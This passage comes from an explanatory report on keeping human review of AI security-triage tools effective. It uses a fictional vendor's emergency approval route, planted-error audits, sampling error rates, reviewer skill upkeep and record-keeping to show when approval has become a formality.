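But the study used a simulated analyst that always gave the correct answer from the dataset, with no allowance for fatigue. It therefore shows how to choose cases for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. Jalalvand and colleagues point out that a real analyst's wrong answers would go into the system's store of validated alerts, with no way to revise them. The system would then give matching alerts the same wrong priority.

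Deferral also fails when a tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The fixed rule accepts a wrong priority whenever at least three of the four classifiers agree on it. On CICIDS2017, the rule was more accurate overall than using no analyst, but not for critical alerts. Tarn should therefore also send people a random sample of the high-confidence cases to check whether they contain fewer mistakes. This check is especially important if a language model rates its own confidence.

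Some uncertainty comes from missing local knowledge. The university's tool gave uncertain verdicts on 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Of those, 15 concerned the same tunnelling service, which lets a computer accept connections from outside the network. Students often run such services, but the tool didn't have that information. If the same question recurs, someone should write down the answer for the tool and set a date to check whether it is still true.

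#### An emergency route

Suppose criminals start exploiting the TarnDrop flaw on a Saturday night and the second reviewer cannot be reached. Tarn needs a shorter procedure for such cases, or people will improvise one. The deputy head of product security could publish the workaround after one engineer has tested it, without waiting for a second approval. Someone who took no part in the decision would review it by Monday noon.

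The short procedure should skip as few steps as possible. Tarn cannot take back a published advisory, so someone still has to test the workaround. The deputy should record why she couldn't wait, what she skipped and what evidence she had. The later review should assess whether the decision was reasonable at the time and whether it worked.

The disadvantage is that people may overuse the procedure because it is convenient. If Tarn uses it twice a week, either the normal procedure is too slow or people are calling ordinary work urgent. The head of product security should see a monthly count of its uses.

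### Planted errors and audit samples

Tarn can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some among the tool's drafts, much as Bono did. It can take an old report that turned out to be genuine, attach a draft refusal with a plausible reason, and put both in the review queue. The mail system has to block these drafts in case someone approves them. Staff should know that Tarn plants errors, but not when.

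If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their measured rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. A test with 20 planted errors can reveal a serious problem, but it is too small to show which of two analysts is better, so Tarn should not use it to rank people.

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice the kinds of mistakes Tarn thought of. To find others, Tarn can have someone triage a random sample of rejected reports from scratch. This person should not see the earlier verdict, because it could mislead her as it may have misled the first reviewer.

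Suppose a reviewer rechecks 300 rejected reports and finds that none was genuine. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If 1% of rejections were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this rate, here 3/300.

If Tarn's tool drops sixty reports a day, it drops about 15,000 in a working year. The clean sample is encouraging, but it does not rule out a 1% error rate, which would mean 150 lost reports a year. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, she would have to recheck about 3,000 dropped reports.

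A sample can also miss a problem with one kind of flaw. Elastic's sample of 300 old reports missed weaknesses in whole categories, which Elastic found only when it tested the full history. If Tarn's 300 reports were spread evenly over ten categories, each would have 30, and finding no errors in one category would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%. Tarn should therefore sample more reports from the categories where a missed flaw would do the most harm.

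### Keeping reviewers' skills

Reviewers may need recent practice at the work they check. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their day sorting such emails.

Some people may lack the skill to begin with. SecureFlag, which sells security training, analysed 805,663 attempts by developers to fix flaws on its training platform and found that about a quarter failed, according to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*. About three in ten failed for broken access control, where a program lets people do or see things they shouldn't. This was also one of the categories in which developers were least likely to ask for a hint, which suggests that many did not know they were wrong.

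SecureFlag's technology chief, Emilio Pinna, argues that developers who cannot fix a flaw themselves cannot reliably check an AI's fix. This is plausible but too strong as a general rule, since a good test can show that a fix fails even if the tester could not have written the fix. SecureFlag also sells training, and training exercises differ from real work. For Tarn, the danger is a fix that blocks Kobler's particular link but leaves a similar one working. A reviewer who understands the cause will try the similar link.

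Reading the tool's explanations is a poor substitute for practice. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a lot when they had learned the least. Tarn's analysts can practise on the random 10% of reports that they judge before seeing the tool's answer. New analysts should work without the tool until they can triage common kinds of report themselves. The university gave its tool only to analysts with at least six months' experience. Working without the tool slows newcomers down when a busy team wants their help, but if they never learn to triage unaided, Tarn may have no competent reviewers in a few years.

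It is still unclear how much practice is enough. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that the security practitioners it studied worried more about over-reliance than about hallucinations. It proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without AI, while the researchers vary the explanations, sources and confidence ratings. This could show who needs the most practice and which displays help.

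### What to record and watch

For each decision, Tarn should be able to find out who approved what, and on which evidence. For the refusal of Kobler's report, the record would contain:

- the exact draft, and the versions of the model and its instructions
- the original report, the older report it supposedly repeated, and any test results
- which of these Adeyemi opened
- his own judgement, if he gave one before seeing the tool's
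- his decision, and his reason if he changed the draft
- when he started and finished
- what happened later, such as an appeal or an attack

Software can collect most of this automatically. The university's system kept every draft, search and version of the instructions, so the researchers could compare them with the closing reports. They found that analysts had deleted the tool's stated uncertainty in 26 of the 108 tickets. The analysts may have had information that the tool lacked, but a later reader would see a firm conclusion with no sign that the tool had marked it as uncertain. Tarn should keep the tool's statement of uncertainty and add the analyst's reason for dismissing it.

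These records help Tarn notice when approval has become a formality, although each warning sign can have a harmless explanation.

| What to watch | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, separately for refusals and acceptances | Analysts overturn acceptances but never refusals | The refusals are right |
| Time per approval | Many approvals take less time than reading the report | The reports are exact repeats |
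| Evidence opened | Analysts approve refusals without opening the report | The screen already shows the whole report |
| Reasons for decisions | Analysts copy the tool's wording | The case is routine |
| Reopened cases | None for months, although Tarn refuses many reports | Researchers accept the refusals |
| Corrected advisories | Customers find errors that Tarn's own tests could have shown | The facts changed after publication |
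| Planted errors | Analysts catch fewer than before | The new ones are harder to spot |

The override rate is especially easy to misread. If analysts change 2% of drafts, the tool may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. Planted errors help to tell which. The low override rate is probably a good sign if analysts catch 18 of 20 planted errors, but not if they catch only four.

Tarn should avoid turning these figures into targets. An analyst who must spend a minimum time on each approval can leave the window open while she does something else. A team that gets into trouble for every corrected advisory may stop issuing corrections, which would leave customers with the wrong instructions.

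The head of product security should decide in advance what result would make her act. For example, if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted refusals in a month, the tool stops drafting refusals and analysts handle those reports themselves. She has to find out whether the reviewers lacked time, evidence or skill before she turns that function back on. A vendor whose product runs in hospitals may want a much higher threshold.
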